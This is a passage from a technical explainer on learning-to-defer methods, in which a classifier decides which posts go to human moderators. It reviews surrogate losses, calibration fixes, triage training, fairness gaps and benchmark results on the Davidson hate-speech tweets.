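Mozannar and Sontag had no record of a real moderator's decisions on these tweets, so they simulated three reviewers, including two whose accuracy depended on dialect. An existing language model used each tweet's wording to estimate the probability that it was in African-American English, and they counted it as such if the probability was above 0.5. The first reviewer gave the correct label with probability 0.9 on all tweets. The second did so with probability 0.75 on African-American English tweets and 0.9 on the rest, and the third with probability 0.9 on African-American English tweets and 0.75 on the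 rest. Otherwise, the reviewers picked a label at random.

The network was a convolutional neural network (CNN), which detects informative sequences of three to five words. Its design and word representations both date from 2014, so its 89.5 per cent accuracy is weak evidence of how well current language models would do. Mozannar and Sontag split the tweets at random into 60 per cent for training, 10 per cent for validation and 30 per cent for testing, and repeated the experiment on five such splits.

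They compared joint training, at α = 1, with staged training and with an oracle. Like staged training, the oracle trained its classifier alone, but it then applied the optimal deferral rule using the reviewer's true accuracy and the tweet's dialect group, information no real system would have. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Simulated reviewer | Reviewer alone | Joint | Staged | Oracle |
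|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | 89.76 | 93.36 | 93.22 | 93.57 |
| Weaker on African-American English | 84.28 | 92.91 | 92.42 | 93.22 |
| Weaker on other tweets | 80.40 | 90.42 | 90.60 | 91.09 |

Every team of classifier and reviewer did better than either alone, but the choice of training method made little difference. With the reviewer who was weaker on African-American English, joint training was ahead by 0.49 percentage points, or about 36 of the roughly 7,400 tweets in the test set. The staged method's results varied by 0.40 points from split to split. With the reviewer who was weaker on other tweets, the staged method was slightly ahead. Mozannar and Sontag concluded that both methods were close to optimal.

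The oracle's results suggest why. It beat joint training with each of the three reviewers, even though it trained its classifier without taking the reviewer into account. Most of the remaining room for improvement was therefore in deciding which tweets to defer, and adapting the classifier to the reviewer could have helped only a little.

The reviewers were also less uneven than those in the image tests, where joint training had a clearer lead. On CIFAR-10, joint training beat the staged method by about 1 point on average. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, it led by 1.6 points for reviewers who knew between 30 and 90 classes.

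The simulated reviewers' mistakes were random within each dialect group, so they were as likely to misjudge a blatant threat as an ambiguous joke. A rejector could learn only how their error rate varied with dialect. Real moderators probably make more mistakes on ambiguous posts, which are also hard for the classifier, and this experiment cannot show how either method performs in that case.

### A team less even-handed than its members

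Mozannar and Sontag also compared the false positive rates for tweets in African-American English and other tweets. A false positive here is a tweet that the system flags as hateful or offensive although its reference label is "neither". The fairness gap, which is the difference between the two rates, was 0.226 for the classifier alone.

| Simulated reviewer | Reviewer alone | Joint | Staged | Oracle |
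|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | 0.03 | 0.294 | 0.449 | 0.32 |
| Weaker on African-American English | 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.449 |
| Weaker on other tweets | 0.08 | 0.231 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Adding the even-handed reviewer, whose own gap was only 0.03, made the system much less fair. The staged team had a gap of 0.449, about double that of the classifier alone.

Mozannar and Sontag do not identify the cause, but routing alone can produce this effect. Imagine 100 innocent tweets in each dialect group, of which the classifier wrongly flags 40 in African-American English and 18 in the other group, a gap of 0.22. Suppose the classifier has high confidence in the 40 wrong flags and low confidence in the 18. The rejector then sends only the 18 to the reviewer, who corrects 16 of them. Total errors fall from 58 to 42, but the gap grows to 0.38.

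Joint training did not clearly reduce the gap. It had the smallest gap of the three methods with two of the reviewers and the largest with the third, and its gap was never below the classifier's 0.226. The surrogate does not include dialect, so there was no particular reason to expect an improvement. Mozannar and Sontag suggest that joint training would make it easier to add a fairness constraint on the whole team, because both the classifier and the rejector can adapt, but they did not test one. A platform that introduces deferral would need to measure false positives for the team as a whole, since no one could have seen the problem here from separate figures for the classifier and the reviewer.

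### When the estimated chance of being right exceeds one

The deferral output, p⊥, also gives an estimate of q, the probability that the reviewer is right. At the optimum p⊥ = q/(1 + q), so q = p⊥/(1 − p⊥). An output of 0.444 therefore corresponds to a reviewer who is right 80 per cent of the time. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, pointed out that this formula gives impossible probabilities whenever p⊥ is above one half, such as 1.5 for an output of 0.6.

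Verma and Nalisnick showed that the estimated chance of the reviewer being right often exceeds 1. On CIFAR-10, with a simulated reviewer who was right 75 per cent of the time on five classes and guessed on the others, this happened for 39.4 per cent of the test images. They then capped those estimates at 1 and measured the *expected calibration error*, the average distance between the estimated chance of being right and how often the reviewer was right. The error was 7.58 per cent, and the estimates overstated how often the reviewer was right.

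The consistency proof still holds, because it concerns the perfect minimiser, which a real network only approximates. This doesn't matter much if the platform only wants to know which output is highest, but it does once reviews have a cost, because the decision then depends on how far q exceeds p. With an estimate of 1.5, the platform would send the post to the reviewer at almost any price.

Verma and Nalisnick's alternative replaces the single choice among K + 1 outputs with K + 1 separate yes-or-no questions: is the post harmful, is it acceptable, will the reviewer be right? This is the *one-vs-all* approach. With φ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)), which is small when z is large and positive, their loss on one post is

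φ(g_y) + [sum of φ(−g_k) over the wrong labels k] + 1{m = y} · φ(g⊥) + 1{m ≠ y} · φ(−g⊥)

Minimising this loss raises the score of the reference label and lowers the scores of the others. It also raises the deferral score if the reviewer was right and lowers it otherwise. The function 1/(1 + e^(−g)) converts each score g separately to a value between 0 and 1. For the post with label probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and q = 0.8, the best outputs are 0.7, 0.3 and 0.8, and the network defers as before. Verma and Nalisnick proved that this loss is consistent too. In the CIFAR-10 test, the network trained with it had a calibration error of 3.01 per cent.

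Verma and Nalisnick also tested the one-vs-all loss on the Davidson tweets, using the same type of CNN and a reviewer simulated by another model. They averaged the results over six runs and plotted the error against a limit on the share of tweets the reviewer could take. They report that the one-vs-all loss did better than two confidence-based methods, the cross-entropy surrogate, and a method that alternates between training the classifier and the deferral rule. This is modest evidence that better calibration also means fewer moderation errors, because they published curves but no table of accuracies, and they fixed α at 1 for the cross-entropy surrogate even though tuning can improve it. They also warn that one-vs-all classifiers may perform poorly when data are scarce or classes are very unequal in size, and only 5.8 per cent of these tweets are hateful.

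### Later repairs

Cao and colleagues, including Mozannar, traced the impossible estimates to the loss's symmetry, meaning that it treats deferral as just another label. They proved that any consistent symmetric loss of this form has the same defect, so softmax itself is not the cause. The label probabilities must add up to 1, while the reviewer's chance of being right is a separate number between 0 and 1, and a symmetric loss doesn't account for the difference. Capping the estimate at 1 doesn't solve the problem, since 1 is still far too high for most reviewers. Their loss applies softmax to the labels and estimates the reviewer's accuracy separately, which keeps both in range and preserves consistency.

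Montreuil and colleagues separate the two tasks completely. Their network has one set of outputs for the labels, trained with ordinary cross-entropy, and a yes-or-no output for each expert that estimates the chance that the expert is right. They object to the original surrogate partly because both of its terms apply when the reviewer gets a post right, so that post counts double in training. They also object to one-vs-all because it treats the labels as unrelated questions, even though exactly one label is correct. In tests with many experts on Fashion-MNIST, their loss beat the original surrogate in all 36 matched comparisons.

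Researchers have also found that these losses can leave the classifier *underfitted*, meaning that it learns the labels less well than it could. According to *When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), with a single reviewer this happens only if the loss includes a penalty for each review. Mozannar and Sontag's general formula shows how, because it weights each output by the highest penalty on that post minus the output's own penalty. If a review adds a penalty of c and the reviewer is wrong, the penalty is 1 + c for deferring and only 1 for a wrong label. Every wrong label then receives a weight of c, so training slightly rewards wrong answers.

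On average this adds c(1 − q) to the weight of each label. With c = 0.05 and q = 0.8, it adds 0.01 per label, or 0.03 in total for the three Davidson labels, whose genuine weights add up to 1. With a thousand labels it would add 10, far more than the genuine weights. The effect should therefore be small in a moderation system with two or three labels. For systems with more labels, Liu and colleagues describe two remedies, a correction after training and a modified loss.

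With several reviewers, underfitting appears even when reviews are free. Each label's output is P(y | x) divided by 1 plus the sum of the reviewers' accuracies. If two labels have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, one reviewer with an accuracy of 0.8 shrinks the difference between their outputs from 0.40 to 0.22. Ten such reviewers shrink it to 0.04, which makes the right label hard to pick out.

The 2020 surrogate remains in use despite these criticisms. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) still presents it as a standard consistent loss. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) caution more generally that consistency does not determine how efficiently a loss uses data.

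The repairs also reduce the reviewer's influence on the classifier. In both the one-vs-all loss and the fully separated loss, the terms that train the label scores are the same whether the reviewer was right or wrong. The reviewer's decisions can affect the classifier only through layers that the label and deferral outputs share. If the two outputs have separate networks, the classifier is the same one that staged training would produce, and it cannot give up accuracy on the posts the reviewer judges best to gain accuracy on others.

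## Alternating between classifier and deferral rule under a limit on human review

Another way to fit a classifier to its reviewer is to train it only on the posts that the reviewer won't handle. *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2021) presents a method that does this ("triage" is their term for deciding who labels which post). The method alternates between choosing which training posts to defer, given the current classifier, and improving the classifier on the others. The platform sets a limit, b, on the share of posts that can go to the reviewer, and this limit applies during training, so it affects what the classifier learns.

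### Ranking posts by what a review saves

Start with a classifier that is already fixed. The expected saving from having the reviewer label a post with text x is

D(x) = E[ℓ(h(x), y) | x] − E[ℓ(m, y) | x]

Here ℓ is a loss function that scores an answer against the reference label, so D(x) is the classifier's expected loss minus the reviewer's. If ℓ counts errors, D(x) is the reviewer's chance of being right minus the classifier's. Deferring a post lowers the total expected loss by D(x), regardless of which other posts are deferred. The best rule is therefore to defer posts in order from highest D(x) to lowest, stopping when the share deferred reaches b or when D(x) is no longer positive.

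Okati and colleagues write this as a threshold: defer when D(x) > t, where

t = the value of τ ≥ 0 that minimises E[τb + max(D(x) − τ, 0)]

As τ rises, this expression changes at a rate of b minus the share of posts whose saving exceeds τ. It is smallest when that share equals b, or at τ = 0 if the share of posts worth deferring is less than b. The threshold τ works like the cost per review, c, in the earlier rule. A platform that can't put a price on a review, but knows how many posts its reviewer can read, can set the limit b instead of c.

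Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, restate the ranking rule for a budget of k reviews. They point out that each further review saves no more than the one before, because the most useful reviews come first.

A strict threshold can fail when posts tie. Charusaie and Samadi (2024), in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*, describe a case in which the input carries no information about a binary label and the reviewer is always right. Every post's saving then equals the threshold of 1/2, so the rule defers nothing and the error rate is 50 per cent. With b = 0.4, deferring a random 40 per cent of posts would cut the error rate to 30 per cent.

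### The training loop

If the classifier can change too, Okati and colleagues update the ranking and the classifier in turn:

1. Train the classifier on all the training posts, with no deferral.
2. For each training post, subtract the reviewer's loss from the classifier's loss, and rank the posts by the result.
3. Set aside the posts with the largest positive differences, up to a share b.
4. Update the classifier by gradient descent on the remaining posts, then go back to step 2.

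The update can leave out the deferred posts because the classifier's errors on them don't count. In practice, training ranks the posts within each small batch, and the only extra work is sorting them.

This example uses six invented posts and b = 1/3, so the reviewer can take two of them. The loss is cross-entropy with natural logarithms.

| Post | Classifier's probability for the reference label | Reviewer's chance of being right | Classifier's loss | Reviewer's loss | Difference |
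|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bring matches" | 0.30 | 0.95 | 1.20 | 0.05 | 1.15 |
| A user quoting abuse she received | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| A gaming joke about killing | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| An open threat | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| A question about bus times | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.11 | −0.05 |
| A coded insult | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.39 | 1.61 | −0.22 |

The top two posts go to the reviewer, which cuts the average loss over the six posts from 0.70 to 0.37. The classifier does worst on the coded insult, but that post stays with the classifier because the reviewer does even worse on it. The reviewer would do better than the classifier on the gaming joke, but the top two posts have already reached the limit on human review.

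The classifier now trains on the other four posts. Suppose this raises its probability for the correct label to 0.50 on the coded insult and 0.75 on the gaming joke, and lowers it to 0.15 on "bring matches" and 0.25 on the quoted abuse. Averaged over all six posts, the classifier's loss rises from 0.70 to 0.74, but the team's loss falls from 0.37 to 0.22. The same two posts top the next ranking, by a wider margin.

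### Deferring new posts

The ranking uses the reference label and the reviewer's decision, which a platform doesn't have for a new post. Once the classifier is final, Okati and colleagues therefore mark each training post "defer" or "keep" and train a second network to predict the mark from the text. This network, the rejector, gives each new post a score between 0 and 1, and posts that score above a cut-off go to the reviewer.

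Charusaie and Samadi proved that learning from such marks can fail, because a single mark doesn't separately record whether the classifier erred and whether the reviewer did. For example, 100 training posts might have identical text, with only the reviewer right on 40 of them. Those 40 are marked "defer" and the other 60 "keep", with ties counting as "keep". If both the classifier and the reviewer were right on the 60, always deferring this text would give no errors, while keeping it would give 40. If only the classifier was right on them, deferring would give 60 errors and keeping would still give 40. The marks are the same in both cases, so training a rejector on them cannot reliably produce the better rule. Estimating the classifier's and the reviewer's accuracy separately avoids the problem.

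### When a classifier trained alone can be improved

A classifier trained for full automation has the lowest average loss over all posts that its model class allows. At that minimum, the gradients of the individual posts' losses sum to zero, so a tiny change to the weights that lowers the loss on some posts raises it by the same total amount on others. Deferring some posts removes their gradients from the sum. Unless the removed gradients summed to zero, the remaining gradients have a nonzero sum, and adjusting the weights to fit the remaining posts will lower the team's loss.

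Proposition 4 of Okati and colleagues puts this in symbols. Write θ for the classifier's weights, θ₀ for the weights that are best under full automation, r_θ for the best deferral rule for the classifier h_θ under the limit b, and V for the set of texts that r_θ₀ defers. If

∫_V E[∇_θ ℓ(h_θ(x), y) | x] dP ≠ 0 at θ = θ₀

then

L(h_θ₀, r_θ₀) > min over θ of L(h_θ, r_θ)

The gradient ∇_θ ℓ measures how the loss on one post changes with θ, and the integral adds up these gradients over the deferred posts, weighted by how common they are. The second line compares staged training on the left with the best joint solution on the right.

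With a limited model class, the condition will usually hold. It fails if the classifier gives the true label probabilities for every text, because the expected gradient of the cross-entropy is then zero for each text. This fits the earlier result that, with unlimited data, joint training gains nothing when the model class contains the best possible classifier.

Okati and colleagues illustrated the proposition with 72 synthetic points, each with a single feature between −3 and 3. The model predicted a number instead of a label. The correct value followed a shallow S-shaped curve on two of four equal stretches of this range and a steep one on the other two, but the model could fit only one such curve. The simulated reviewer gave the correct value plus random noise, with a variance of 0.008 and 0.004 on the shallow stretches and 0.001 and 0.002 on the steep ones. The experiment set no limit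 on deferral.

| Predictor | Deferral rule | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for full automation | None | 0.0053 |
| Trained for full automation | Best rule for this predictor | 0.0020 |
| Trained together with deferral | Best rule for this predictor | 0.0009 |
| Trained together with deferral | Best rule for the fully automated predictor | 0.0031 |

Adding deferral after training removed more than half of the error, and training the two together removed more than half of the remainder. Joint training seems to have done this by fitting the predictor to the shallow curve and leaving the steep stretches to the reviewer. With these noise levels, a perfect fit to the shallow curve with the rest deferred would give an expected error of (0.001 + 0.002)/4 = 0.00075, close to the 0.0009 that joint training reached.

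### Replacing one part alone

The last row of the table matters to anyone who maintains such a system, because the predictor that gave the best result with its own deferral rule did worse than the staged pair when used with the wrong rule. Its error was 0.0031, not much better than the expected error of about 0.0038 from sending everything to the reviewer. A jointly trained predictor can be very inaccurate on the cases it was supposed to defer, and with the wrong rule it has to classify some of them.

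A platform could make this mistake by installing a jointly trained classifier behind its existing rejector. In the six-post example, an old rejector that kept "bring matches" would pass it to a classifier that now gives the correct label a probability of only 0.15. Changing the limit carries the same risk. If a platform trains with b = 0.4 and later cuts deferral to 10 per cent by raising the cut-off, the posts that are no longer deferred go to a classifier that trained without posts like them.

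The deferral rule needs refitting whenever the classifier changes, and both need retraining after a large change in the review limit. Tests before release should measure the error of the two together. Staged training has a practical advantage when review capacity is unpredictable, because a classifier trained on every post performs better when the limit changes.

### A local optimum

Okati and colleagues proved that each round lowers the team's loss if the update steps are small enough, and that the method converges to a local minimum on the training data. A different pair of classifier and deferral rule may still do better, as one did in the queue of 100 posts.

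For strongly convex losses, which have a single lowest point when the deferral rule is fixed, they also bound the gap between the final pair and the best one:

gap ≤ 4H²Λ_max / [Λ_min² (1 − b)²]

H caps how fast the loss can change with the weights, and Λ_min and Λ_max are the lowest and highest curvature of the loss. More training doesn't shrink this bound, which grows with the review limit b and is 25 times as large at b = 0.8 as at b = 0. The bound doesn't cover neural networks, including the classifier in the moderation test, because their losses are not convex.

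### The hate speech test

For moderation, Okati and colleagues used the Davidson tweets and took the majority vote as the reference label. They simulated the reviewer by drawing one of each tweet's three to five crowd labels at random. If two of three workers chose "offensive" and one chose "hate speech", the simulated reviewer was right with probability 2/3. The classifier and the rejector were both convolutional networks of the 2014 design that Mozannar and Sontag had used.

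There were four baselines. Score-based triage trains the classifier on every tweet and always defers the share b on which the classifier is least confident. Confidence-based triage compares the classifier's confidence with a single number for the reviewer's average accuracy. Surrogate-based triage is Mozannar and Sontag's method. Full automation triage uses staged training, with a rejector that approximates the best deferral rule for the fixed classifier.

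Okati and colleagues report that their method reached the lowest error of all, at b = 0.8. They published the results as curves, without a table of error rates, so it is hard to judge how much better the method did than staged training.

A limit of 0.8 lets the reviewer label four tweets out of five. With no limit, the rejector sent almost every tweet to the reviewer, which Okati and colleagues took to mean that people were more accurate than the classifier on every kind of tweet. On this data, then, automation mostly saved labour and added little accuracy. By contrast, a platform that can review only 5 per cent of its posts would still train its classifier on nearly all of them, so joint training could change the classifier very little.

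The test also favoured the reviewer, because the reviewer's decisions and the reference labels came from the same people. Suppose three annotators each independently choose the correct one of two labels 80 per cent of the time. One of them, drawn at random, will agree with the majority 84 per cent of the time, while an equally accurate fourth annotator who did not vote will agree with it only 74 per cent of the time. A reviewer drawn from the voters is also right more than half the time on any tweet with an outright majority, so the test contained almost nothing like the coded insult, which the reviewer usually gets wrong. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) describes a cleaner arrangement for chest X-rays, in which several radiologists agree on the reference label and the reviewer is a radiologist who took no part.

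The method needs several decisions on each post to estimate how often the reviewer would be right about it. Gomez Rodriguez notes in *Learning under algorithmic triage* that few public datasets have them. A platform with one reviewer will normally have at most one decision per post. Mozannar and colleagues tried the method this way on the same tweets, using one randomly chosen annotator's label for each. It was 90.6 per cent accurate, the lowest of seven methods, though the best reached only 92.6 per cent. They point out that the method was not designed for this setting. With one decision per post, the reviewer's estimated chance of being right is either 0 or 1, so a single careless click can determine whether the classifier trains on that post.

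## A loss that lets the classifier ignore posts the reviewer gets right

Once the alternating method assigns a post to the reviewer, it removes that post from the classifier's training. Mozannar and colleagues get much the same effect through the loss function alone, using a single network and ordinary gradient descent. Their 2023 paper also shows that a consistent loss can miss a perfect pair of classifier and deferral rule even when the model class contains one, and that no efficient method can guarantee finding such a pair.

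Punzi and colleagues redrew an earlier diagram of joint training, changing the example from a radiologist and chest X-rays to a platform that flags posts for moderation. During training, the network takes the text of a post as input and computes three scores: "flag", "don't flag" and "defer". The loss function combines these scores with the reference label and the reviewer's past decision, and gradient descent adjusts all three scores at once.

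For a new post, the network computes the three scores from the text alone, and the highest score determines what happens to the post. Mozannar and Sontag's network works the same way and differs only in the loss used to train it.

### Why a consistent loss can miss a perfect pair

Consistency concerns the minimum over all possible functions. A platform that trains a linear model or a small network searches a much smaller set, and the classifier and deferral rule with the lowest surrogate loss in that set may not be the pair with the fewest errors. *Realizable consistency* addresses the case where the model class contains a pair with no errors. A loss has this property if minimising it within the class then finds such a pair.

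Mozannar and colleagues proved that the cross-entropy surrogate lacks this property, using a small counterexample. Here it is with the three labels from the Davidson tweets and four kinds of post:

| Kind of post | Share of posts | Reference label | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 37.5% | offensive | right |
| B | 25% | hateful | wrong |
| C | 12.5% | offensive | wrong |
| D | 25% | neither | wrong |

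Each of the network's four scores can respond to only one kind of post. A score equals c on that kind and 0 on the others, with the same c for all four scores. A perfect pair still exists, in which the deferral score responds to A, the "hateful" score to B, the "offensive" score to C and the "neither" score to D.

The lowest cross-entropy loss this perfect pair can reach is 1.22. It stays that high because of kind A. The network defers these posts and the reviewer gets them right, but the label term still adds to the loss because the output for "offensive" is low. Moving the "offensive" score from C to A brings the loss down towards 0.69 as c grows, so minimising the loss leads to that change. All four scores are then 0 on kind C, and the classifier has to guess among three labels, so it is wrong two times out of three. The overall error rate is 8.3 per cent, when zero was possible.

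The one-vs-all loss lacks realizable consistency too.

### Finding a good linear pair is hard

A better loss cannot remove the whole difficulty. Take the simplest useful case, with two labels and a flat boundary for both the classifier and the rejector. Without a rejector, linear programming finds a perfect flat boundary efficiently whenever one exists. Mozannar and colleagues proved that adding the rejector changes this completely:

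Suppose a linear classifier and a linear rejector with zero system loss exist. For any fixed ε > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm is guaranteed to find a linear pair with error of at most 1/2 − ε, unless NP = RP.

An algorithm is "polynomial-time" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Few computer scientists believe that NP = RP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve using random choices. With two labels, giving every post the more common label already keeps the error at or below 1/2, so the theorem rules out any guarantee of doing noticeably better than that, even when a perfect pair exists.

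The proof turns a problem already known to be hard into a deferral problem. For example, a policy might count a post as harmful only if it passes two linear tests, one for threatening language and one for naming a real target. The reviewer marks every post acceptable. A perfect team defers every post that fails the target test and lets the classifier apply the threat test to the rest. The reviewer is right about the deferred posts because a harmful post has to pass both tests.

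The same translation works for any two flat boundaries and leaves the error rate unchanged. An algorithm that finds a good classifier and rejector would therefore learn the overlap of two half-spaces (the regions on one side of a flat boundary). Khot and Saket proved in 2011 that this is hard, even if the goal is only an accuracy above 1/2 by a fixed margin.

This is a worst-case result, and a real queue of posts may be much easier. The result still restricts the choice of loss function. Algorithms can minimise convex losses efficiently, so a convex loss that always led to the perfect linear pair would contradict the theorem. A loss with realizable consistency for linear models therefore cannot be convex, whereas the cross-entropy surrogate is.

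### An exact method for small datasets

For small datasets, Mozannar and colleagues minimise the number of team errors without using a surrogate. They write the task as a *mixed-integer linear program*, an optimisation problem with a linear objective, linear constraints and some variables that must be whole numbers. Commercial solvers handle such problems by systematically searching the possibilities.

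Each training post i has two yes-or-no variables. The variable r_i is 1 if the rejector defers the post, and t_i is 1 if the classifier mislabels it. The classifier's error counts only if the post is not deferred, which would be the product (1 − r_i) · t_i. A linear program can't contain that product, but for values of 0 and 1 it equals max(0, t_i − r_i). The program therefore adds a variable φ_i and solves

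minimise the sum over posts of φ_i + r_i · 1{m_i ≠ y_i}, subject to φ_i ≥ t_i − r_i and φ_i ≥ 0

Because the solver is minimising, it sets each φ_i to the lowest value allowed, which is the classifier's counted error.

Further constraints tie the yes-or-no variables to the flat boundaries. With labels coded as +1 and −1 and classifier weights w, one of them is

K · t_i ≥ γ − y_i (w · x_i)

where γ is a small positive margin and K is a large constant. If the post falls on the wrong side of the boundary, y_i (w · x_i) is negative, the right-hand side is positive, and t_i has to be 1. Two similar constraints make r_i match the side of the rejector's boundary on which the post falls.

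A platform can also add its own rules to the program. Capping the share of deferred posts takes one extra constraint, as does requiring the team's error rate to be equal for two groups of users. The equal-error constraint could address the dialect gap found in the Davidson tests, although equal error rates on training posts do not guarantee equal false positive rates on new ones.

The method needs two yes-or-no variables per post, so training on 70 per cent of the Davidson tweets would take about 35,000 variables. Mozannar and colleagues report that running time rises with the number of training posts, and they consider the method practical only for moderately sized problems. Punzi and colleagues list two limitations, the amount of computation the method needs and its restriction to linear functions. The linear functions can use the numerical features that a pretrained language model computes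 from each text, which makes the second limitation less severe.

### The realizable surrogate

For larger datasets and for neural networks, Mozannar and colleagues propose a smooth loss called the *realizable surrogate*. On one post, it is

L = −2 log( [exp(g_y) + 1{m = y} · exp(g⊥)] / [exp(g₁) + … + exp(g_K) + exp(g⊥)] )

The sum in the denominator includes the deferral score. In terms of the softmax outputs, the loss is −2 log(p_y + p⊥) if the reviewer is right and −2 log p_y if the reviewer is wrong.

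The formula comes from the team's chance of being right. Suppose we sample one of the network's outputs, using the softmax values as probabilities. The team is right if we draw the reference label, or if we draw the deferral option and the reviewer is right. This has probability p_y + 1{m = y} · p⊥, and the loss is minus twice its logarithm. Madras and colleagues started from a similar mixture, but they computed separate losses for the classifier and the reviewer and then averaged them.

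The factor of 2 keeps the loss above the system loss when the logarithm is to base 2. If the network mislabels a post that the reviewer would have got right, the wrong label has the largest output, so p_y + p⊥ is at most 2/3. The loss is then at least −2 log₂(2/3) ≈ 1.17, which is more than the system loss of 1 for that error. Without the factor, this minimum would be only 0.58.

Take a post on which the network's outputs are 0.5 for the correct label, 0.1 for the wrong label and 0.4 for deferral. With natural logarithms, the two losses are:

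| | Cross-entropy surrogate | Realizable surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer right | −ln 0.5 − ln 0.4 = 1.61 | −2 ln 0.9 = 0.21 |
| Reviewer wrong | −ln 0.5 = 0.69 | −2 ln 0.5 = 1.39 |

When the reviewer is wrong, the losses differ only by the factor of 2, and both fall as the classifier puts more weight on the correct label. When the reviewer is right, the cross-entropy surrogate can't go below 1.39. The realizable surrogate adds the outputs for the correct label and deferral, so a high value for either one brings this loss close to zero.

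The difference matters most once the network strongly favors deferral. Suppose the outputs are 0.05 for each label and 0.90 for deferral, and the reviewer is right. The team will get this post right, but the cross-entropy loss is 3.10, almost all of it from the label term. The slope of the loss with respect to the correct label's score is −0.90, so training pushes the network hard to fit a post that the classifier will never label. For the realizable surrogate, the loss is 0.10 and the slope is −0.005, so a small model can use its capacity on posts that the reviewer gets wrong.

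This is also why the loss has realizable consistency. Suppose the model class contains a perfect pair and allows all the scores to be multiplied by a constant, as linear models and common neural networks do. Multiplying the perfect pair's scores by ever larger numbers pushes its highest output towards 1 on every post. That output is either the correct label or a deferral to a reviewer who is right, so the loss approaches zero. Any pair that minimises the loss must then have a loss of zero, and because the loss is never below the system loss, that pair makes no errors. In the example with four kinds of post, the perfect pair's loss goes to zero, while the pair chosen by minimising cross-entropy cannot get below about 0.35.

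The loss isn't convex, so gradient descent could stop at a poor solution. But Mozannar and colleagues found that it reached zero training error in the tests on data with a perfect linear pair.

### Tests on synthetic data

To create such data, they sampled points in 30 dimensions and chose two random flat boundaries. One boundary separated the reviewer's side from the classifier's side. On the reviewer's side, a coin toss set each label, and the reviewer always knew the label. On the classifier's side, the other boundary determined the labels, and the reviewer was wrong 30 per cent of the time.

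With enough training points, the integer program and the realizable surrogate both came close to zero error. In the paper's summary of results on realizable synthetic data, the surrogate was 97.9 per cent accurate, compared with 91.8 for the one-vs-all loss, 89.1 for cross-entropy and 87.0 for alternating training. The older loss by Madras and colleagues did best, at 99.2 per cent. This fits the theory, since that loss is also realizable-consistent, but the paper's text describes all the earlier methods as failing on this kind of data.

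In a noisier version of the experiment, no pair of classifier and deferral rule could avoid all errors. One label in ten on the classifier's side was random, and the reviewer was wrong 40 per cent of the time there and 10 per cent of the time on the other side. The lowest achievable error was 7.5 per cent. With 1,000 training points, the integer program had an error of 11.2 per cent, the realizable surrogate 17.8 per cent and cross-entropy, the best of the earlier methods, 21.4 per cent. The integer program minimises training error exactly, so the 3.7 points between its error and the lowest achievable probably come from fitting noise in a small sample. The surrogate is faster, but its error was 6.6 points higher than the integer program's, which is a large loss of accuracy for the gain in speed.

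The surrogate also performed best on CIFAR-10 images with a simulated reviewer who had mastered some classes. With a simple three-layer network, it beat the next best method by an average of 0.8 points and a maximum of 2.8.

### The hate speech benchmark

In a moderation experiment, Mozannar and colleagues compared seven methods on the Davidson tweets, with one randomly chosen annotator as the reviewer. The classifier and rejector were small neural networks that took sentence features from a pretrained language model. They averaged the results over five random splits of the data.

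They published coverage only as curves. In *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) reran three of the methods in the same setting and reported numerical values for both accuracy and coverage, averaged over three runs. All values in the table are percentages.

| Method | Team accuracy, 2023 | Team accuracy, 2024 | Coverage, 2024 |
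|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence cut-off | 92.6 | not run | not run |
| Realizable surrogate | 92.4 | 91.8 | 54.8 |
| Staged training | 92.1 | not run | not run |
| One-vs-all | 91.9 | 92.2 | 58.6 |
| Cross-entropy | 91.3 | 91.6 | 44.6 |
| Madras and colleagues' loss | 90.7 | not run | not run |
| Alternating training | 90.6 | not run | not run |

The simplest method, the confidence cut-off, was the most accurate, and it ignores where the reviewer is strong or weak. It beat the realizable surrogate by only 0.2 points, or about 10 of the roughly 5,000 test tweets. The surrogate's lead over cross-entropy shrank from 1.1 points in 2023 to 0.2 in the rerun, where the surrogate's accuracy varied by 0.6 points between runs.

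The losses differ much more in coverage than in accuracy, so the coverage figures would be more useful to a platform choosing between them. With the one-vs-all loss, the classifier decided 14 percentage points more of the tweets than with cross-entropy, and the team was slightly more accurate. The reviewer would have about 700 fewer of the 5,000 test tweets to review.

The realizable surrogate has no clear advantage here, which isn't surprising. Its guarantee applies when a perfect pair of classifier and deferral rule exists, which is unlikely for tweets on which the annotators disagreed. The pretrained features also give the classifier much more information than the models in the synthetic tests had. Results were similar on the other data with real human decisions. Of the nine such tasks in the paper's main results, the surrogate was the most accurate method on three and the confidence cut-off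 on four.

### When the reviewer is away

A jointly trained classifier's mistakes on deferred posts have no effect while the reviewer is working. They become a problem if the reviewer is ill, the queue overflows or the platform runs the classifier alone overnight.

In the earlier queue of 100 posts, the jointly trained team makes 3 errors and the staged team makes 12. If the reviewer is away and the classifier decides everything, the joint classifier makes 30 errors and the staged one makes 20. If the reviewer is unavailable for a random share a of the posts, the expected number of errors is 3 + 27a with joint training and 12 + 8a with staged training, so joint training is better until the reviewer is unavailable for about 47 per cent of the posts.

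However, the reviewer's absences may not be random. The joint classifier in that queue is wrong on half of the gaming posts, while the staged classifier gets them all right. If the reviewer tends to be away on busy gaming evenings, joint training could lose its advantage much sooner.

Ignoring posts also wastes training data. A large network can learn general features of harmful language from a post even if it will never have to label that post. Mozannar and colleagues therefore add a term that trains the classifier on every post. With a weight λ between 0 and 1, the loss becomes

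L_λ = −λ · log(p_y + 1{m = y} · p⊥) − (1 − λ) · log( exp(g_y) / [exp(g₁) + … + exp(g_K)] )

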